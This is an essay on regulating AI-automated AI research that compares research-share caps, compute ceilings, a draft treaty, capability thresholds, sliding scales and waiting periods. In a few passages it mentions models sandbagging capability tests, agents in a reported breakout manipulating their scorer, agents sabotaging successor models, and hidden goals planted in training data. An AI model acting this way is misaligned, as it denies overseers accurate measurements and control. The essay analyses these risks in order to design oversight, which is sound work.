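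METR has since added longer tasks and open-ended ones to its tests, and its newest results support both sides of the argument. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the longer tasks give the strongest models more room to show what they can do. The open-ended tasks show that a single time horizon can't describe an agent that codes very well but designs useless evaluations.

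More tasks may not solve the deeper problem, which Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* is that AI capability has no good scale. A rise of one degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but a rise of one point on a benchmark may represent a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Scores can therefore rank models without showing how much better one is than another. If Lewis is right, "twice as capable" has no firm meaning, and a limit that tightens in proportion to a capability score would have an unreliable basis.

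Surveying staff doesn't solve this problem. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that a survey of how employees used the model gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. OpenAI's poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred its newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, has some of the same problems. Deeper access helps, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

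The share of research done by agents is at present hardly more precise than a measure of their capability, since Anthropic's share could be anything from 0% to more than 90% depending on the definition. A law could remove most of that spread by choosing one definition, and the remaining error would come from raters who disagree about individual tasks. The share would then probably be the more precise measure, but it still wouldn't show what agents are able to do, which is what the objection is about.

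A rough capability estimate can also be enough for some decisions. A regulator who wanted extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above four hours would not need to know whether Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours or 40, since even the bottom of its interval is above four. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" would also be enough. A wide interval is a problem when a developer has to prove that a model is below a threshold. With an interval that reached 66 hours, Anthropic could not have shown that Opus 4.6 was below 40. Putting the burden of proof on developers would at least give them a reason to pay for harder tests.

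Access is the larger practical obstacle. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models, but the agents that matter here are those developers use before release. The unreleased models in METR's Anthropic study were better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. A capability test meant to replace the share would have to cover such models, and outsiders can currently test them only if the company agrees.

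## Limit the amount of research instead of the share

A regulator that can't measure the agents' capabilities could instead limit how much research they do. Under an absolute limit, the developer in the earlier example would stay at 300 autonomous units a month even as its total output grew.

### What a regulator could count

The broadest option is to limit the computing power that a developer spends on making models more capable, including experiments, training runs and the agents that help with both. This limit applies whether people or agents lead the work, so it is better suited to controlling speed than a cap on autonomous work, because most of the acceleration at Anthropic seems to have come from people working faster with AI. It does little about the other two dangers, because a developer could still give agents its whole research budget, and training data with a hidden goal planted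 in it takes no more computing power to produce than clean data.

A ceiling on agent-hours (one agent running for one hour) would do more than a percentage cap to keep people in touch with the research. If each autonomous unit takes one agent-hour, a ceiling of 300 agent-hours would leave each of the 90 researchers in the earlier example with about 3.3 units to oversee, instead of the 30 they reached under the 25% cap. The ceiling also limits how many chances agents have to sabotage a successor, though not how much harm they could do with each one. It controls the speed of research less well, because better agents get more done in an hour.

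A limit on the number of agents running at once matters most if agents might act together faster than people can respond. Anthropic's 30,000 agents could work up to 21.6 million hours in a 30-day month. A monthly limit of that many agent-hours would also allow a company to run 300,000 agents for three days, which a limit of 30,000 agents at once would prevent. A company could still run each agent ten times as fast, so neither limit would be of much use unless the regulator also sets how much computing power one agent may use.

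Regulators could also limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, in a single training run. Larger runs generally produce more capable models, so this ceiling limits how much the next model can improve. But it leaves most research unrestricted, since final training runs account for only a minority of spending on computing power for R&D, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each one. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that rapid growth in this practice could derail rules based on training compute.

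### A treaty with fixed thresholds

The most detailed plan for absolute limits is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and want governments to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces four numbers:

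- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.

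Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP but two years to perform 10^24, so a forbidden run on an undeclared cluster of that size would be impractically slow.

The main ceiling is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the computing power that the ceiling allows. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded it, though people could keep using them.

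A ceiling on training would not be enough by itself, because researchers would learn to get more from the same number of operations. So the treaty would also restrict research on better general training methods, ways to train across small unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, the coalition would interview researchers, monitor where they work, place auditors in high-risk organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. It could also inspect suspected sites in any member country up to 20 times a year.

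Scher and colleagues explain how progress could undermine all this if the research ban failed. They cite an earlier estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors who now need to watch clusters of 16 H100s would need to watch pairs of H100s in two years, and eventually home computers would be dangerous. Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have brought about two years of ordinary progress at once, and another such advance might come with little warning. A different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start.

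The treaty focuses on preventing new training and lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this was workable partly because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. A year later, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's R&D. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models are doing, which the draft's commentary describes as much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

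### A research budget that inspectors could audit

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a less drastic plan, published in November. Companies would keep their chips but use more of them to serve customers and fewer for research. It would work in four steps:

1. The company logs every workload in hours of chip time. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the code and data, and the agent that started the job, if there was one.
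2. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and staff then separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 randomly sampled projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
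4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the illustration, a company without restrictions devotes 66% of its computing power to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. (The 66% includes two percentage points for customer use that later feeds into training.) With the slowdown, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

The published sample would be a useful check. Suppose 5% of the computing power that a company classes as harmless goes to capabilities research. If the company samples projects in proportion to the computing power they use, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. Six such reports over 12 weeks would almost certainly include one, though a reader would still have to recognize it from the company's own description.

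Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company that reports using 20% for research could be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reports.

### Why 20% is not a fixed amount

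The 20% applies to research led by people as well as by agents, which is a real improvement on a cap on autonomous work. But it is still a share, so the permitted amount rises whenever the company buys more chips. Here the company starts with 100 units of computing power:

| Total computing power | Research at 66% | Research at 20% | Research under a fixed ceiling of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 | 20 | 20 |
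| 200 | 132 | 40 | 20 |
| 330 | 218 | 66 | 20 |

The permitted research doubles when the total doubles, and once the total has grown 3.3 times, the company may do as much research as before the slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. A company whose total grew at that rate would be allowed 66 units of research again in about 16 months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power is growing faster than the world's, so they might get there sooner.

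A lower share gains more time. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that American companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for capabilities, and at the same growth rate it would take nearly three years to return to 66 units. But the nonprofit, which forecasts AI progress, acknowledges that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, and that the time would be more valuable later.

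Turning either plan into an absolute limit would be simple in principle. The log already records chip-hours before anyone converts them into percentages, so a regulator could set a fixed ceiling of 20 units.

### How quickly a fixed ceiling loses force

Even a ceiling of 20 units would not hold the amount of research constant. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same compute allows three times as much research after one year and nine times as much after two. The table shows the effect of other rates of progress, and how soon a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission under the draft treaty, could do what takes 10^24 FLOP now.

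| Efficiency gain per year | What a fixed ceiling buys after two years | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times as much | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 2.0 |
| 20 times | 400 times | 1.5 |
| 50 times | 2,500 times | 1.2 |

Current estimates cover this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about six, with results from one to 50 depending on the model family. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of ten and an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate of about 20, but it measures the fall in the compute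 needed to match a capability that someone has already reached, which may be easier than reaching it first.

The estimates are uncertain partly because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, especially for the later stages of training. A regulator who wanted to hold the amount of research constant would have to lower the ceiling every year without knowing by how much. If the regulator cut it by two-thirds a year to offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and the real gain was tenfold, the ceiling would allow 11 times as much research after two years.

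A good reply to this argument is that all these estimates come from years in which developers were also using more computing power, and some algorithms help larger models more than smaller ones. The transformer is the best-known case. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, it needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design at a scale of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. Part of the measured progress therefore came from building bigger models, and a ceiling would prevent that part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over a decade at small scales. An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000 times.

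A ceiling might also slow the search for better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the biggest past advances took large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on spending on computing power, so a slowdown in spending also slows algorithmic progress. If this is right, a ceiling on all capabilities research would remain effective for longer than a ceiling on training runs, because it would restrict experiments too.

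This reply probably reduces the erosion but doesn't stop it. Epoch AI's post notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute, and names better data as the more likely cause. The model by Whitfill and colleagues also rules out by assumption an acceleration driven by software alone, which a regulator would fear most.

Still, a ceiling on computing power can slow progress a great deal even as it loses force. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, the effective total grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold over two years. Under a fixed ceiling, only the algorithms would improve, and the total would grow ninefold over the same period. The draft treaty is meant to halt progress, though, and a ceiling would only slow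 it.

### Who would bear the cost

A ceiling on computing power stops useful work along with dangerous work, since a large training run for medical research looks much like any other. The draft treaty would let its technical body exempt medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that companies shift resources only after automated research crosses a defined risk threshold, and that they put some of those resources into serving customers and developing new applications. Waiting spares harmless work for now, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a developer has crossed the threshold.

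Dean and Larsen's plan would burden the public less than the treaty because it would increase the computing power available to customers. However, AI Futures Project warns that under a long international agreement, the chips that companies divert from research could accumulate and allow a very fast acceleration if the agreement collapsed.

A ceiling can also favour developers who have already reached it. Under the treaty, the owners of those 50 to 100 large models could keep using them, while a newcomer could not legally train an equivalent one. The United States and China could each veto a change to the thresholds. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would cede America's lead in AI, which would give the United States a reason to resist it.

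Setting the same ceiling for every company would not treat them equally either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability differs by a factor of up to 61 between developers. With the same budget, the most efficient company could reach much higher capabilities than the least efficient one. Every company would also have a stronger reason to improve its efficiency, which makes the ceiling less effective.

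Someone therefore needs the power to revise the number quickly. The draft treaty lets the head of the technical body tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the two leading governments accept it, so a dispute between them could restore the old, looser number.

### Checking a total and checking who led the work

A laboratory's use of computing power is easier to inspect than most of its other activities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls computing power detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and notes that very few companies make the chips. An inspector can count chips and compare the computing use a laboratory reports with its electricity consumption.

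Hidden sites are harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Better algorithms let dangerous work run on fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. By these figures, the site needed for such a model went in two years from one that governments could probably find to one they might miss.

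At a known company, the difficult part is deciding which work improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define this category precisely. A company could also pay an outside firm to generate training data, so that the research wouldn't count toward its own total. For safety work, AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the results and most of the code. Companies would then have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research, because competitors would get the benefits too.

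It is even harder to verify who led each piece of work. The code and data behind a job usually indicate its purpose fairly well, but they don't show whether a person understood the plan or just approved it. The log in Dean and Larsen's proposal would help by showing which agent started a job, though the agent may have been following detailed instructions from a researcher. An auditor checking a compute ceiling can also concentrate on the largest jobs, since mistakes about small ones barely change the total, but that doesn't work for checking the autonomous share of 15,000 tasks if each task counts equally.

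This advantage disappears if the ceiling depends on a ban on research into better algorithms, because inspectors would then have to watch people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An earlier version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have required monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of some researchers. Checking the autonomous share would be tedious and often inconclusive, but it would not require a government to track scientists' movements.

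## Tie the limit to capability, or make new models wait

A capability-indexed limit tightens as agents improve, while a percentage cap and a fixed ceiling stay where the regulator sets them. The indexed limit can tighten in steps, with stricter rules for any model that crosses a threshold, or on a sliding scale, with a smaller allowance after every measured gain. A waiting period limits how soon a new model may help build the next one.

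### Thresholds that companies already use

Many frontier developers' safety policies include capability thresholds, which mark the level at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 such policies and lists these thresholds among the parts they share.

For automated AI research, some thresholds measure what a model can do and others measure how fast the developer is progressing. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter:

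- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has a "High" level for a model that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. That is a measure of capability. A model can reach the "Critical" level in either of two ways: by being a better research scientist than people are, or by producing a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.
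- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, also uses both measures. Its capability threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Its speed threshold is AI use that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a speed threshold, which the October 2024 version put at two years of average progress in one year. In a filing before its stock market listing, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the current policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

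Speed thresholds have a clear advantage over a cap on autonomous AI's share of research, because they register faster progress whether it comes from agents working alone or from people working with AI. But they register it late. If a developer has to work at five times its 2024 pace for three months before anyone declares the threshold crossed, it will already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. Someone also has to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and new methods, and AI's contribution is still in dispute at Anthropic even after METR's study.

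A capability threshold can take effect earlier, because a developer can test a model before putting it to work. But the test may not accurately predict what the model will do inside the company.

### What should follow when a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The fifth, as Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI*, would block the training or deployment of models above a capability threshold if they lack matching gains in safety and security. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar idea from Amodei's September essay, in which a model that reached a checkpoint would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Requiring evidence of safety is a much more direct condition than holding agents to a percentage,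 but someone has to know what good evidence looks like.

The Institute for Progress's plan to shift resources away from risky research also relies on thresholds. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a developer exceeded one, the government would offer it incentives to move computing power and staff away from that research. Some of them could go to work that makes further automation safer, such as research on alignment or on society's resilience to new AI abilities.

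The plan does not yet set a numerical threshold, and IFP leaves open whether one should depend on the speed of research or the kind of capability being developed. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, to write guidelines on rapid capability gains, and asks Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year.

The best argument for this plan is that someone who doubts AI research will ever accelerate out of control can still accept a strict rule that applies only if it does. People who disagree about slowing AI down often disagree about how much acceleration is possible, and the evidence is consistent with both views. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032, but also Epoch AI's benchmarking, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

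Incentives may be too weak, though. A company that expects its next model to earn tens of billions of dollars will not move its best researchers for a modest tax credit. The plan is also less restrictive than it may sound, because IFP accepts that AI might still improve much faster under it than it does today.

### A sliding scale

A sliding scale replaces the steps with a formula. For the running example, suppose the regulator sets

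autonomous units allowed = 1,200 ÷ time horizon in hours

A developer whose agents have a 4-hour horizon is allowed 300 autonomous units a month. The allowance falls to 75 at 16 hours and to about 19 at 64 hours. These figures are invented, and a developer's actual horizon may not follow this path.

The formula keeps the allowance multiplied by the horizon at 1,200, so total danger stays constant if the danger of each unit of autonomous work rises in proportion to the horizon. Nobody knows whether it does. If danger per unit rises more slowly, the rule is too strict, and an allowance of 19 units does look very strict. When one unit is an hour of skilled human work, an agent would use up the monthly allowance less than a third of the way through a 64-hour task.

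A regulator could choose a gentler formula by adding an exponent, a:

autonomous units allowed = 300 × (4 ÷ horizon)^a

| Exponent | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | Effect of a fourfold error in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 | None |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 75 | Allowance wrong by a factor of 2 |
| 1 | 300 | 75 | 19 | Allowance wrong by a factor of 4 |

An exponent of 0 gives a fixed ceiling, and an exponent of 1 gives the original formula. The last column shows the main difficulty with sliding scales, which is that a limit that responds more strongly to capability also responds more strongly to mistakes about capability.

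In year 1, the agents actually have a 16-hour horizon, so the developer should be allowed 75 units. If the test measures 4 hours, the developer is allowed 300 units, and if the test measures 64 hours, only 19. Errors of this size are realistic. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the same formula would allow 226 units at the low end and 18 at the high end.

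A stepped limit is less sensitive to measurement error. Suppose the rule allows 300 units for horizons below 8 hours, 100 for horizons from 8 to 32 hours, and 25 above that. A developer whose model has a true horizon of 16 hours gets 100 units whether the test result is 9 hours or 30. But a fourfold error would still put the model in the wrong band, and the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6's horizon covers all three bands.

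### When the test can't be trusted

When a model exceeds the range of a test, the result is only a minimum, such as "at least 16 hours". A step rule can often work with a minimum, but a sliding scale can't, since the allowance could be anywhere from 75 units to almost nothing. The law could put any such model in the strictest band, though that would be hard on a developer whose model had only just exceeded the range.

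Underperformance is harder to deal with. If a low score brings a larger allowance, a developer gains by scoring badly. Giving the agent poor tools or too little time will lower the score without falsifying anything. A misaligned model might also hold back if it recognized the test. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei warns that powerful models may evade assessments, and he describes how the agents in the July breakout tried to manipulate the system that scored them. thezvi similarly thinks a determined company could game mandatory risk reports without much difficulty.

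In the example, a model with a real horizon of 64 hours that behaved like a 16-hour model under test would get its developer 75 units instead of 19. A regulator could catch some such cases by comparing tests with work records. If agents fail 30-hour tasks in the test but regularly finish them for the company's own researchers, the test understates their ability. This check is possible only once the agents are in use, and only if inspectors can see the records.

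The last weakness is abrupt change, which takes two forms. The first is the sudden drop in the allowance at each threshold. Under the steps above, a developer whose agents score 7.9 hours may do 300 units, while one whose agents score 8.1 hours may do only 100. Companies will try hard to score just below the line, and two-thirds of the allowance will depend on a difference far smaller than the test can measure. A regulator could phase in the lower allowance over a few months or use many small steps, but small steps bring the rule closer to a sliding scale and bring back the problem of precision.

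Capability can also pass a threshold between tests. If the horizon doubles every four months and the regulator tests every three, it can grow 1.7-fold before the next test. To make sure that no untested model passes 16 hours, the regulator would have to act at about 9.5 hours. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the horizon could grow eightfold between tests, and the regulator would have to act at 2 hours. Faster progress therefore requires a lower trigger or more frequent tests.

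### Combining several indicators

A rule can use more than one test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of metrics for tracking automation and argues that none is sufficient alone. The metrics are meant to show the extent of automation, the rate of AI progress, and what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

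That last idea helps explain why the autonomous share is a poor guide to risk. Automation can narrow the gap, for instance by freeing researchers from routine work so they have more time for checking, or by leaving detailed logs that human colleagues would not. It can also widen the gap by producing more work to review and leaving fewer people who understand it. Two developers with the same share may therefore have gaps of very different sizes.

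The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose include several that a rule could combine, depending on the danger:

| Danger | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| Progress too fast for safeguards | Tests of AI research ability; how the developer divides its computing power; the share of research spending that goes to capital, not staff |
| Lost understanding and control | How researchers spend their time; later reviews of which errors oversight missed |
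| Sabotage by misaligned agents | Incidents in which AI subverted the research; what permissions agents have; how far AI makes high-stakes decisions |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, computing use and capital share relatively straightforward for a company to track, and reviews of past oversight the most laborious. For governments, they suggest confidential reports on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing use and capital share, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Those totals would protect trade secrets but couldn't trigger a limit on one company.

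According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time as another measure that could help pace frontier development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. It doesn't depend on a list of tasks that agents can exhaust, and it would probably be harder for a model to fake than a research assignment. But a base model has had only pre-training, so the score doesn't reflect what later training adds, including much of what makes an agent useful.

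How a rule combines its indicators also matters. Suppose each of three indicators misses a dangerous rise in capability 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Limit tightens when | Dangerous rises missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator crosses its threshold | 20% | 10% |
| Any of the three does | 0.8% | 27% |
| At least two of the three do | 10% | 3% |

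Requiring two out of three indicators does better than relying on one on both counts. But this depends on the strong assumption that the indicators are independent, and a company that wants to look slow can skew all three reports at once. It would help to take the indicators from different sources, such as an outside laboratory's tests, the data centre's logs and the company's audited accounts. A model that hides its ability in the tests, for example, has no obvious way to change the wage bill in the accounts.

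Chan and colleagues recommend tracking these metrics but do not propose turning them into a legally binding formula. They note that policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. A percentage cap is one such requirement, and the metrics would show whether it was improving oversight.

### How a waiting period works

A waiting period avoids most of these measurements. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal, under which every company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

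Anthropic has adopted a waiting period for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period over time. Parekh notes that Amodei calls his company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

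In one respect this rule is broader than a cap on autonomous work, because it bars the new model from capabilities research even as a person's assistant. Covering assistance makes sense, since most of the acceleration at Anthropic seems to have come from people working faster with AI. The rule is also easier to inspect, because the inspector can check a log of which model worked on which job and doesn't have to judge whether a person was really in charge.

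The waiting rule restricts almost nothing else. During the wait, the developer can run any number of older agents. Afterwards, it can hand all of its research to the new model, including high-leverage decisions such as what to train the successor to do.

Because the older model keeps working, a wait of 60 days delays the next model by less than 60 days. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, and that the next generation would take 120 days with the new model's help. That is as much work as the old model would support in 180 days. With a 60-day wait, the developer does 60 days' worth at the old speed and the remaining 120 at the new speed, which takes 80 days. The next generation arrives after 140 days, a delay of 20. In general, if the next generation takes longer than the wait,

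delay = wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule has little effect when each model is only slightly better than the last, and the most effect when models improve in leaps. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fair in that the rule gets stricter as the feedback gets stronger, without anyone having to measure the feedback.

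The wait also gives people time to examine a model before it works on its successor, which could reduce the risk of sabotage if they can act on what they find. Under the waiting period alone, a model that did badly in every safety test could still start work on day 61 unless the agency extended the period. Amodei's testing principles would fill this gap because, as Parekh summarizes them, government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases.

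Some evidence suggests that extra time is useful. Anthropic separately pushed back the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The number comes from Anthropic, which doesn't say how many of the issues were serious.

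Drafters would have to close at least two loopholes. A developer could release a series of models, none of them "significantly" better than the last. Ten improvements of 7% each nearly double a model's performance, so the law would need to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait. The law would also have to say when training ends. If the 60 days start after pre-training, much of the wait might pass while the company is still training the model in other ways and couldn't have used it for research anyway.

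### Is it long enough?

Most of the criticism has been that the waiting period is too short. Häggström calculates that if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model that people can no longer stop, and all research halts during each wait, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous. On the same assumptions, six 60-day waits would gain 360 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate, and let research continue with the older AI model during the wait. They found that a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the delays are this short because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one, which is the effect in the upper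 rows of the table above.

These results depend on a speculative forecast, but they are hard to reconcile with Amodei's hopes. His September essay suggested that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait gains 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and the 60-day wait gains only 2.1. At the 60-day wait's rate, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days, and it would probably take longer because the rate falls as the wait grows.

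A natural reply is that the agency could lengthen the period, and that extending an existing rule is easier than passing a new one in an emergency. Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the direction but thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown. He wants to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

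That disagreement depends largely on China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. If they kept their present pace, a delay of 126 days would use up well over half of the American lead. But the article argues that they would slow down too, because they rely on following American work. Without American work to follow, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The article concludes that restrictions on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

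A wait of two or three months therefore seems acceptable even without China's agreement, but a wait long enough to gain a year or two might not be. A waiting period also doesn't stop a company from selling the new model. Unless the developer or the government restricts access, a foreign laboratory could use an American model for its own AI research while the model's American developer is still waiting to do so.

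### Who checks the wait, and who controls it

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't currently tell whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days, and that the company decides for itself where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. That makes the exemption for safety work a weakness. If a new model spent its first two weeks building a better tool for finding flaws in training data, the company could reasonably call that safety work, even though the tool would also make the next model more capable. Dean and Larsen's rule for computing power, which counts work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, would be sensible to borrow.

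Amodei proposes addressing the general problem with embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees and could check the model logs without publishing them. thezvi supports the idea but says companies have so far not given the full access they promised, since they have intellectual property to protect.

Another objection is that the regulator would have too much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control it, and that leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not have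 to wait. A start-up that caught up might have to, though, and by then the incumbents would have years of practice with the rules.

This objection applies more to the agency's power to lengthen the wait than to the wait itself. A fixed period of 60 days gives officials little discretion, while an open-ended power to extend it could let them delay one company's model longer than another's. A law could require the same extension for every model above a stated capability, but that would turn the waiting period into a step rule and bring back the problem of measuring capability.

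Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait on its own. He thinks a company that believes its work could destroy the world should delay unconditionally. Anthropic would lose ground to its rivals if it delayed alone, which is the usual reason for making such a rule law. Under a law, every American frontier developer would lose the same number of days, although, as the table shows, the delay would set back a developer more if its new model were a bigger advance.

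### The rules on the same developer

The next table shows how each rule applies to the developer in the running example. Its human-led work grows from 900 to 2,700 to 8,100 units a month, and its agents' horizon grows from 4 to 16 to 64 hours. All of these figures are invented, and the horizon's fourfold yearly growth is a round number chosen to make the comparison clear.

| Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | What the regulator has to measure |
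|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cap | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | Who led each piece of work |
| Fixed ceiling | 300 | 300 | 300 | The amount of autonomous work |
| Steps at 8 and 32 hours | 300 | 100 | 25 | The right band for the agents' capability, and the amount of autonomous work |
| Sliding limit, 1,200 ÷ horizon | 300 | 75 | 19 | A precise capability score, and the amount of autonomous work |
| 60-day waiting period | No limit | No limit | No limit | When training ended, and which model did each job |

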